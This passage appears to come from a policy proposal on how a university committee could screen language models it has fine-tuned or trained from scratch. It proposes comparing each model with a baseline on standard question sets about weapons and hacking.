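For a model that a university has fine-tuned, it makes more sense to ask what the university changed than to add every possible harm to the list. A list that broad would flag most language models, since nearly all of them could help write a fraudulent e-mail. Testers could ask the original model and the new one the same questions about weapons and hacking, and count how often each gives a useful answer. This takes much less work than testing a biological model, because standard sets of questions already exist for some of these subjects. A large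 increase in useful answers would mean that the fine-tuning had added a dangerous skill or weakened the safeguards, possibly by accident, and the committee would then review the model in full.

A language model that a university trains from scratch has no original to be compared with, so the committee could compare it with the most capable open-weight model from a company instead. University models will usually be weaker, so most would pass at once. If one did better at a dangerous task, the committee would need specialists in that field, and a panel chosen for its knowledge of viruses should send the model to them if the task is in another field.
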